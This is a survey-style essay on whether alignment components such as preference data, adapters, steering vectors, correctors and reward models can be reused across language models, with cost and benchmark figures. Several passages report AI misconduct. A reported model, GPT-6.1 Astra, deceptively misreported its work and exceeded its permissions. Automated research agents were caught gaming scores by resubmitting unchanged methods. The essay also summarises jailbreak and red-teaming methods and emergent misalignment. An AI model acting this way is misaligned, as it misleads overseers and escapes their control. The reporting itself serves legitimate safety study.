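# Reusing One Alignment Component Across Many Models and Criteria

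## What is a reusable alignment component?

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend. It should help with what people ask, refuse what it ought to refuse, and not make things up. Developers mostly align one model at a time. An alignment component is any separable thing that does part of the work of alignment, such as a dataset, a written policy, a small set of added weights, or a second model that scores or rewrites answers. A component is reusable if a developer can make it once and apply it to other models or requirements without starting over. How widely it can be reused depends on what it is and where it acts, and both follow from how language models get their behaviour.

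### How a language model gets its behaviour

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

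Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example questions with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two answers, and a person's or another model's judgement of which answer is better.

One way to use such data is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. Under the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model), the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

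P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of −log P over the recorded judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and too much optimisation against it makes the answers worse.

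*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, cuts out the reward model. For any reward r, the model that does best under the RLHF objective has a known form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model to it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference r(x, a) − r(x, b), and a developer can fit the preference formula directly with the language model's probabilities. DPO therefore produces no separate reward model to reuse in the next project. But the algebra also implies that a pair of models, one before alignment and one after, has an implicit reward in the ratio of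 their probabilities, and some methods for sharing alignment use that ratio.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for an open model family with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two models are made from the same base: Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct answers, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Each goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Each model has its own dataset for each stage, so the developer had to run post-training twice even though the models share a base.

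### Where a component can act

Suppose a company serves five models. Small is an open-weight chat model (anyone can download its weights) with 7 billion parameters. Large belongs to the same family and has 70 billion. The company made Support by fine-tuning Small on customer-service records. Other comes from a different developer and splits text into different tokens. Rented is closed, so the company can only send it text through an API and get text back. The company also has two written policies, one for its public product and one for schools, which makes ten combinations of model and policy. Ordinary post-training would take eight runs, one for each policy on each of the other four models, and could not be used on Rented.

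The table sorts components by where they act on the target model, meaning the model whose behaviour the company wants to change.

| The component acts on | Examples | What the company needs from the target model | Where a component made for Small can attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, before it starts | Preference data, reward model, written policy | All the weights, and a training run per model | Small, Large, Support, Other |
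| Weights | Adapter, weight difference | All the weights, in matrices of the same shape | Small, Support |
| Activations | Steering vector, probe | Access to the layers while the model runs | Small, Support |
| Next-token probabilities | Anchor model | Scores for every possible next token, over the same vocabulary | Small, Large, Support |
| Finished answers | Corrector, safety classifier | Text only | All five |

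Attaching is a low bar. It means that the parts fit, not that the combination behaves well.

Preference data and reward models are easy to reuse across models because preference data is plain text and reward models take plain text as input. Reusing them saves labelling, but each model still has to be trained. A written policy differs from the other components in its row because the company can use it to label training data or put it directly in the prompt, which requires only text access. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt method called URIAL that needs only three worked examples and one set of standing instructions.

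An adapter is a small set of weights that developers add to a model and train while the model's own weights stay fixed. A weight difference is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) trains one small module each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty on LLaMA-2, and keeps them outside the base model so that a user can combine or reverse them when the model answers. Each module has 4,096 columns to match the width of the model's hidden layers, so it doesn't fit a model of another width.

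Width also matters for activations, the numbers that a layer produces while the model processes text. A steering vector adds a fixed amount to them, while a probe only reads them, for instance to detect a harmful request. Even when two separately pretrained models have the same width, the same position in their activation vectors may mean different things. Pan and colleagues also warn that changing activations can damage performance on unrelated tasks, even in the model the steering vector was made for.

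Next-token methods change the scores (logits) that the target model gives to possible next tokens, leaving its weights and layers unchanged. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes one such method, emulated fine-tuning, which takes the implicit reward in an aligned pair of models and applies it token by token to a third, unaligned model. Similarly, a developer can mix the target's probabilities with those of a small aligned model, called an anchor model. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) mix a model's logits from before and after alignment to control how much alignment it gets. Pan and colleagues point out that such methods tend to be limited to one model series because they need a common vocabulary. They also mark all such methods as unusable with closed models. This seems slightly too strict, because their survey includes δ-Unlearning, which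 computes an offset on small models and applies it to a larger "black-box" model, presumably one that still exposes its logits.

Correctors and safety classifiers need only text. A corrector takes the question and the target's answer and writes a revised answer; a safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not. The cost is delay, since a second model has to run. (Pan and colleagues file correctors under "training-free" alignment, although somebody has to train the corrector. The phrase refers to the target.)

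Pan and colleagues ran a small comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with one method for each stage. The unmodified model withstood 37.6% of 500 adversarial prompts. That rose to 66.6% with URIAL and 97.8% with the steering method SCANS. It reached 98.0% with RA-LLM, which they class with methods for finished answers, and 94.6% with SafeDecoding, their fine-tuning baseline. On 753 harmless questions, the refusal rate was 5.1% for the unmodified model, 15.9% with URIAL, 0.8% with SCANS, 36.1% with RA-LLM and 54.4% with SafeDecoding. These gaps are large, but they don't settle which kind works best, because they come from one small model that its developer had already aligned, and the refusal count relied on keywords. The comparison also didn't test moving a method from one model to another.

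### Three kinds of reuse

Papers use "generalisation", "transfer" and "plug-and-play" for several different things. Suppose the company made a component for Small under the public policy. Using it on Other changes the base model, and using it on Support moves it to a later fine-tuned version of Small. Using it for the schools policy changes the criterion, which is the property the component is supposed to secure. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the other two.

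*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates reuse across models from reuse across criteria more carefully than most papers. Its comparison of methods has a column for "policy-agnostic" alignment, which doesn't depend on the target model's weights ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). Another column, "generalizability", covers criteria that were absent from training. RLHF has neither property. Aligner, a corrector, is policy-agnostic but doesn't generalize to new criteria. MetaAligner has both properties, according to its developers.

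Neither column covers Support, the fine-tuned version. Support has the same shapes and vocabulary as Small, so every component in the table attaches to it, but fine-tuning has changed the model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier work that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can erode a model's safety training. The company needs to know whether the component still works on Support, and whether it can restore any safety training lost by fine-tuning on the customer-service records.

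Mixing up these senses leads to apparent contradictions. The survey by Pan and colleagues gives methods that act during generation a tick for generalisation, while *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) finds the same broad class limited in "cross-model generalization". Both can be right, because the survey's tick mostly refers to unfamiliar prompts and attacks, so it does not show that these methods work on other models.

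### The argument for modularity

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligner* that requirements change faster than supervised fine-tuning and RLHF can follow. Yang and colleagues add that most methods for aligning a model to several criteria have to run again for each new model, while models grow and developers replace them quickly. Both groups propose correctors. The company would train one corrector per policy, which means two training runs instead of eight, and could correct Rented as well. If the schools policy changed, the company would retrain only that policy's corrector. If Small got a successor, the company could use the existing corrector on top of it. The compute needed to train a corrector depends on the corrector's size, regardless of the target model's size.

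The developers make this argument for their own methods, and it depends on the corrector working as well on a new target as on the ones they tried.

Another advantage of a reusable component is that it can be tested separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested correctors on their own as detectors of harmful answers. Because correctors return text rather than verdicts, an answer counted as safe if the corrector returned it nearly unchanged. One corrector, ethical-aligner, caught up to 98.7% of the harmful answers, but its precision ranged from 0.175 to 0.600. At the low end, more than four in five of the answers it altered were harmless. A developer can find this kind of fault and swap in a better corrector without changing any target model. Developers still need to test combinations, such as the ten pairs that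 five models and two correctors make, because a corrector that works well on stored answers may encounter an unfamiliar style of answer from another model.

### The opposing premise

The case for modular alignment is easiest to believe if alignment adds only a thin layer to a pretrained model. *LIMA* calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Pan and colleagues cite the hypothesis among their reasons for taking training-free methods seriously. Lambert thinks it is wrong, or at least badly out of date, and gives examples of post-training improving a model's abilities. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 mainly by redoing the post-training, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems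 can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of tests. If post-training changes both a model's abilities and its behavior in the same weights, a component extracted from those weights may carry some of both.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety alignment can be separated from general learning in a model's weights. They subtracted base weights from aligned weights to find the directions in which alignment had changed the model most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems, and separately on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective than when they kept random directions instead. They also trained on a mixture with one-fifth harmful data and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it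 also reduced mathematical accuracy more than removing random directions did. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced activations in overlapping regions. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning.

The experiments used five Llama and Qwen models of at most 7 billion parameters and looked only for linear subspaces, so a more complex separation could exist. A developer might also create such a separation on purpose. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses small datasets to estimate the directions that matter for reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and tries to keep safety updates out of them. It has to re-estimate those directions periodically during training, which suggests that the separation is specific to one model at one point in training and would not transfer to another model.

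Entanglement matters much more for some components than for others. A corrector is separate from the target model, so nobody has to extract it. Weight differences and steering vectors do come from inside a model, so the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues apply to them directly. A weight difference can still be moved whole, with its general learning included. But if the company added Small's alignment difference back to Support, it might recover the refusals and lose some of the customer-service training.

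## What does aligning each new model again cost?

Suppose the company with five models replaces Small with a successor built on a new base model. It has to collect preference data again or regenerate it, run the post-training stages, find settings that suit the new model, test the result for safety, and fix any problems it finds. Developers of open models publish enough information to roughly estimate the cost of the data, the training and the search for settings. The cost of testing and repair is much harder to estimate.

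### What open developers report

Ettinger and colleagues give an unusually full account for Olmo 3 Think 32B. Training and evaluating the model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, or roughly $440,000 at the same rate. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained four copies of the model at once, each with a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Each copy ran on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. The DPO runs needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took another five days. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, which used about 113,000 more GPU-hours.

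They tried several learning rates because theory can't yet tell a developer which settings suit a given base model. Settings chosen for one model can work very badly on another. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an automated agent that fine-tunes a model to fix one safety failure at a time. For comparison, they also fine-tuned with fixed settings chosen by hand for Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a model of nearly the same size, those settings cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%.

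Lambert says that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs, and that the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before it had its final model. Only some of this work has to be repeated for each new model, and none of these developers reports how much. The Olmo team, for example, developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one.

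The ledger in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. It records about 17,200 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning, together about a third of the total for the released model. If Lambert's multiplier is even roughly right for this project, the omitted work took more GPU-hours than the ledger records.

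Data used to be a large expense too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. A team can now avoid much of the labelling by using published data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, without commissioning any new human annotation. The team fine-tuned the model on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, making three passes over the data on 512 GPUs, and then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning on 8 to 32 machines. The stages that train the model to act as an agent brought further expenses. Coding practice requires sandboxes, which are isolated computers where the model can run commands, and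 maintaining that service costs about $10,000 a month.

Two other teams, including the base model's developer, had post-trained the same base model. Repeating the work had some benefit. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Rufus-Air scored 76.9, compared with 33.6 for the developer's version and 29.3 for INTELLECT-3, the other team's model.

These accounts barely cover safety. The Indic accounting excludes tests, the benchmark list of Chang and colleagues includes no safety test, and Ettinger and colleagues count evaluation time without separating safety from mathematics. None of the three quantifies researchers' time or the work of finding and fixing a safety failure after the main training. Any estimate of how much a shared alignment component would save therefore lacks data on some of the expected savings.

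### What sets the work off again

Developers have to redo nearly all of the alignment work for a new base model. They could in principle reuse the old preference pairs, but they often fit their data to the model. Chang and colleagues dropped practice prompts that their model already solved more than 80% of the time and, in some stages, prompts it never solved, to concentrate training on examples the model could learn from. A stronger base model would solve a different set of prompts, so the filter has to be run again. Zhang and colleagues mixed ordinary questions into their safety data to preserve the model's other abilities, and first had each target model write its own answers to those questions. Training in sequence also adds work. Each of Rufus-Air's eight stages starts from the model that the previous stage produced, and all of them change the same weights, so a developer who revises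 the second stage has to rerun the six after it.

Fine-tuning by a customer is easier to overlook because the customer isn't trying to change the model's safety. Even harmless data can erode it, as Ponkshe and colleagues noted. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured a more recent case in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its R1 model to improve their reasoning. Li and colleagues sent these models harmful requests followed by text worded as though the model had already begun planning how to comply. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully, rose from 7.9% before DeepSeek's fine-tuning to 58.6% after it for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts.

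Part of that jump may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the written-out reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and the model only wrote out its reasoning after fine-tuning. But when they scored four other reasoning models both ways, including the reasoning raised the average rate only from about 11% to 16%, far less than a sevenfold rise. The damage also varied between models, and two of the Qwen models withstood the same attack better after fine-tuning. Training a model to reason differently also probably changes it more than training it on customer-service records does, so the 58.6% figure can't be used to predict Support's rate. It is still a reason to run the safety tests again after each round of fine-tuning. If Support fails them, the company that made it has a further problem, because it probably doesn't have the data that Small's developer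 used to make Small safe.

When a policy changes, the base model stays the same, but some of the old preference labels become wrong and some of the old tests become irrelevant. In their work on A3, Zhang and colleagues set one new requirement, that Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct present several viewpoints on political topics without taking a side. Their agent ran ten rounds of data generation, each with five or six new kinds of question. For every kind, it produced 20 questions likely to trigger the failure and 20 harmless ones that resembled them, for a total of 2,000 to 2,400. It then ran 30 rounds of fine-tuning with different settings and mixtures of data. The model's score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed.

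That was for one criterion on one small model. For another criterion, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), they fine-tuned the same Qwen model on published data meant to reduce it, but the model became more sycophantic. This may be partly because they reused the settings that worked best for their own data. Chen and colleagues add that fixing one failure can worsen another, so a developer who changes one part of a policy has to retest the rest.

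### Do successors inherit alignment?

A developer keeps its staff, much of its data and what it learned from the last model, so one might expect each new model to start where the previous one finished, with only the remaining faults to fix.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) looked for this pattern in four generations of Google's open Gemma models, which range from 7 to 31 billion parameters. An evolutionary search generated attacks against each model. It kept the best prompt for each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm, then altered and recombined those prompts for 200 rounds, while another language model judged the answers. The average attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Unmodified harmful requests had lower success rates, but the rate for Gemma 3 was again the highest,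 at 11.3% compared with about 5% for each of the others.

Mitra ran the search only three times per model, with different random seeds. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs per model are too few for any difference to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper claimed significance, but Mitra has since traced those values to a programming error. The judge is another weak point, since a larger model agreed with only 74% of the "harmful" verdicts it checked. Mitra suspects that adding image input, which was new in Gemma 3, disrupted earlier safety training, but a different training recipe would explain the results equally well.

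Prompts developed to attack one model generation got a harmful answer from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Attacks from the Gemma 3 search worked on Gemma 4 in 2.4% of cases, while a new search against Gemma 4 reached a 12.3% success rate. A developer who tested a new model only with the old attacks would underestimate its vulnerability. Developers therefore also have to redo red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, for each new model.

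Li and colleagues ran a broader study, with 32 open models from thirteen families and 4.6 million calls to them. Several families did improve, and the Mistral model from December 2025 was much harder to attack than the one from 2023. But three models from the second half of 2025, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, openPangu-Embedded-7B and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year old. This shows that newer models aren't automatically safer, but it provides little evidence about inheritance because the models come from different developers. A comparison within one family is more useful. Li and colleagues found a large difference in safety between the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next, which share a base model. The difference must come from post-training, which is the part that developers repeat, or from the reasoning that post-training taught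 one of them to do.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release the model in October, after internal tests found that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later GPT-6 models and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, which means paying for more post-training. Neither article gives test scores or the cost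 of the abandoned work, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

### Making repetition cheap

Shared components are one response to these costs. Another is to automate the work so that repeating it is hardly a burden. A3 was an early attempt, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic took the idea further with agents they call automated alignment researchers, which run on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), and a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent would read a shared literature survey, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, receive a score, and post the result for the other four to build on. They repeated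 this for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade training on answers from a stronger model or on the test questions.

For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before).

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that completely solved two benchmarks but left a third where it started would score zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

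For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations of up to five turns. Anthropic says that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. Each of the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

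An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 per failure, plus about 75 GPU-hours of training. Olmo's supervised fine-tuning took about 500 times as many GPU-hours, but the model was much larger and had to learn far more than one behaviour.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues reran the chosen method on one larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gains persisted. The larger model still had to be trained, so they were reusing a training procedure rather than a finished component such as a corrector. To fix all ten failures together in GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, they started a new search for each model, with 12 agents working for a week. At $4 an hour per agent, that costs about $8,000 per model before GPU time, which a developer with a handful of models could easily afford.

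Another test of the approach used a model closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already had some supervised training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of Sonnet 5's 50 or so attempts used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The true gap is probably wider, because the search optimised for that same audit.

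A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues first published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which seems right.

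The objections concern poorly characterised failures. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks whose results people struggle to check. Even without sabotage by the agents, automated work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, and developers would then trust a model that isn't aligned. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by working only on failures with benchmarks, but somebody has to build those benchmarks, and they concede that the benchmarks need adapting to each model as models get more capable. They also expect some harder failures to appear only during agentic work that lasts for days. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its permissions may be one of these. A search can get through 150 ideas in two days because each trial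 takes half an hour, so it would be much slower on failures that take days to appear.

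## What do developers already reuse between models?

Automated search may make repetition less work, but developers already avoid some of it by reusing components. They train new models on old preference data, score answers with reward models that others built, write one policy for a series of models, and run the same safety classifier alongside several models. Nearly all of these components handle plain text, so they are easy to attach, but how well they then work varies a good deal.

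### Preference data

Each preference pair contains two answers written by a model or a person. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls the data on-policy if the answers come from the model in training or a recent copy of it. Otherwise, the data is off-policy. If the company reuses Small's preference pairs to train Other, the pairs are off-policy for Other, so it has to learn from answers it might never write itself.

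Borrowed answers may cause trouble for DPO because its formula compares how much more likely each of the two answers has become since training began. Suppose the target model would write a borrowed answer with probability e^−300, far below the probability of anything it writes by itself, and training raises this to e^−270. With β = 0.1, the answer's implicit reward has risen by 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the rejected answer's probability hasn't moved, the preference formula now gives σ(3), or about 95%, and the push from this example has fallen to about a tenth of its starting strength, even though the model still has practically no chance of writing the answer.

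*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, goes further and says it is mathematically impossible for DPO to teach an answer that the starting model would never generate. That is true only if the answer's probability is exactly zero, and language models give every token some probability. In practice, the model learns slowly from answers it was very unlikely to generate.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested how much this matters. Their off-policy prompts and answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the on-policy data, each model wrote its own answers. The same small preference model, PairRM, judged both sets, so the standard for a good answer was the same. They then trained three models with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2,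 a test of general instruction-following, after correcting for length.

| Model | Win rate before training | After off-policy data | After on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (supervised fine-tuning only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Borrowed (off-policy) answers were worse for Llama and better for the other two. After one round of training on borrowed answers, Zephyr gained 3 points from a second round on borrowed answers but 12.5 points from a second round on its own, which took it to 33.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model early in alignment needs varied examples, which its own answers don't provide, and that a model further along needs good examples close to what it already writes.

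Other results mostly fit this. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model learned more from the answers of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which their developers had already post-trained, learned less from off-policy answers. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from the smaller aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, while EuroLLM's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that the origin of the answers matters and their quality doesn't, but the Mistral result makes this hard to accept as a general rule.

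The kind of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks. But task type can't fully explain the large AlpacaEval gaps that Sun and colleagues measured, since most AlpacaEval prompts are open-ended.

Many developers combine new answers with existing data. Before training, they have the new model write one batch of answers, get a judge to label them, and mix them with existing off-policy sets, as the Tülu 3 team did. They can easily reuse the prompts and the judge, but they need some new answers. If the company had just fine-tuned Other from a base model, it could reasonably start with Small's old pairs and switch to Other's own answers later. It would need to check separately whether Other refuses the right things, because a win rate on AlpacaEval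 measures almost nothing about safety.

### Filtering a dataset once for many models

Developers can also share the work of deciding which training examples to leave out. This is hard because a filter for harmful content will miss harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked instead at what each example would do to a model. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. If an innocent-looking example pushes the weights the same way as a harmful answer does, it is a candidate for removal. Full gradients are too large to store for a million examples, so Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each layer's gradient into two short vectors, u and v. The similarity of examples a and b is then

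s(a, b) = Σ (u_a · u_b)(v_a · v_b),

summed over the layers. They computed gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, for all 939,343 supervised examples in the Tülu 3 dataset. This took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They compared the examples with 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset and removed the fifth of Tülu 3 that matched most closely. The result is a dataset called SafeTulu, which they used to fine-tune four models from three families.

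Compared with training the same model on the full dataset, the success rate of a single-turn attack fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo 2 1B and from 11.7% to 7.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under a multi-turn attack, the rates fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on knowledge, coding and mathematics mostly held up, and over-refusal changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Removing a random fifth of the data did not help the three small models, but it lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.7%, so the choice of examples accounts for only a little over half of that model's improvement.

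This is good evidence that a component that acts before training can transfer between models, since one small Qwen model chose training data that benefited Llama and Olmo models. It is less clear why the filtering helped. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two collections that Tülu 3 includes to teach safety, and some of the removed examples were plain refusals. Reddy and colleagues offer only tentative explanations of what the removed examples have in common. When they removed 40% of the whole dataset instead of 20%, the small Llama model was no safer than with no filtering.

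A related signal carried over between models much less reliably. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from a Qwen and a Mistral model that had both become misaligned this way. They then tested whether insecure code had gradients closer to those of the harmful answers than secure code did. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. With each model's own harmful answers, Mistral reached 0.865 and Qwen 0.604. With the answers swapped, Mistral still reached 0.832, but Qwen fell to 0.247, so a filter built on Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers would have tended to remove secure code first.

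Reddy and colleagues think the link between insecure code and general malice is more indirect than the signal behind SafeTulu, and so depends more on the particular model. That seems plausible, but they tested only two misaligned models. A developer who wants to reuse this kind of filter would have to check it on each new model, which offsets some of the work saved by reusing it.

A developer might also predict what a dataset will do to a new model from what it did to older ones. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such predictions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as deception and sycophancy. Each prediction is about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure clearly more common. They held out the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the test.

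Three leading language models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 on the same AUC scale when they predicted from a description and a sample of the data. When they also saw how weaker models had changed after fine-tuning on the same dataset, they scored between 0.72 and 0.76, and results from a single weaker model accounted for most of the gain. A developer can therefore learn something about one model from the behaviour of another. The best method scored 0.80 without using other models' results on the dataset. One language model inspects the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, another scores the report, and a simple statistical model combines the scores with how common the failure is in general and how often the target model already shows it.

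In these training results, the choice of dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in whether a failure appeared, the choice of model for 19%, and the type of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from the particular pairing of model and dataset, plus noise. Developers of different models could therefore usefully share a warning label on a dataset, but the label would often be wrong for a particular model.

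Filtering with these forecasts gave mixed results. The method kept 756 of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. On Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning on the full set raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 2.1 percentage points, fine-tuning on the filtered set raised it by 0.9, and fine-tuning on 756 conversations chosen at random raised it by 4.1. On GPT-4.1 the increases were 1.3, 1.2 and 0.7, so the random subset did best. These results all come from multiple-choice questions. When an automated auditor held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1, filtering had no reliable advantage over using the full set.

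### Reward models

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so they are always on-policy. Developers reuse the reward model, which learned from answers that particular models wrote. The mismatch is then between those answers and the ones it scores, and its scores may be wrong for answers of a different kind.

This happens even within one project. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model learns from the supervised model's answers, then scores answers from a model that drifts further from the supervised model with every update. The paper proposes retraining the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons whose answers the current model has become more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but it requires the probability the supervised model assigned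 to each answer, which a developer who downloads preference pairs of unknown origin doesn't have. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to watch for answers with unusually high scores and little independent support, and to test the trained model with something other than the reward model used to train it.

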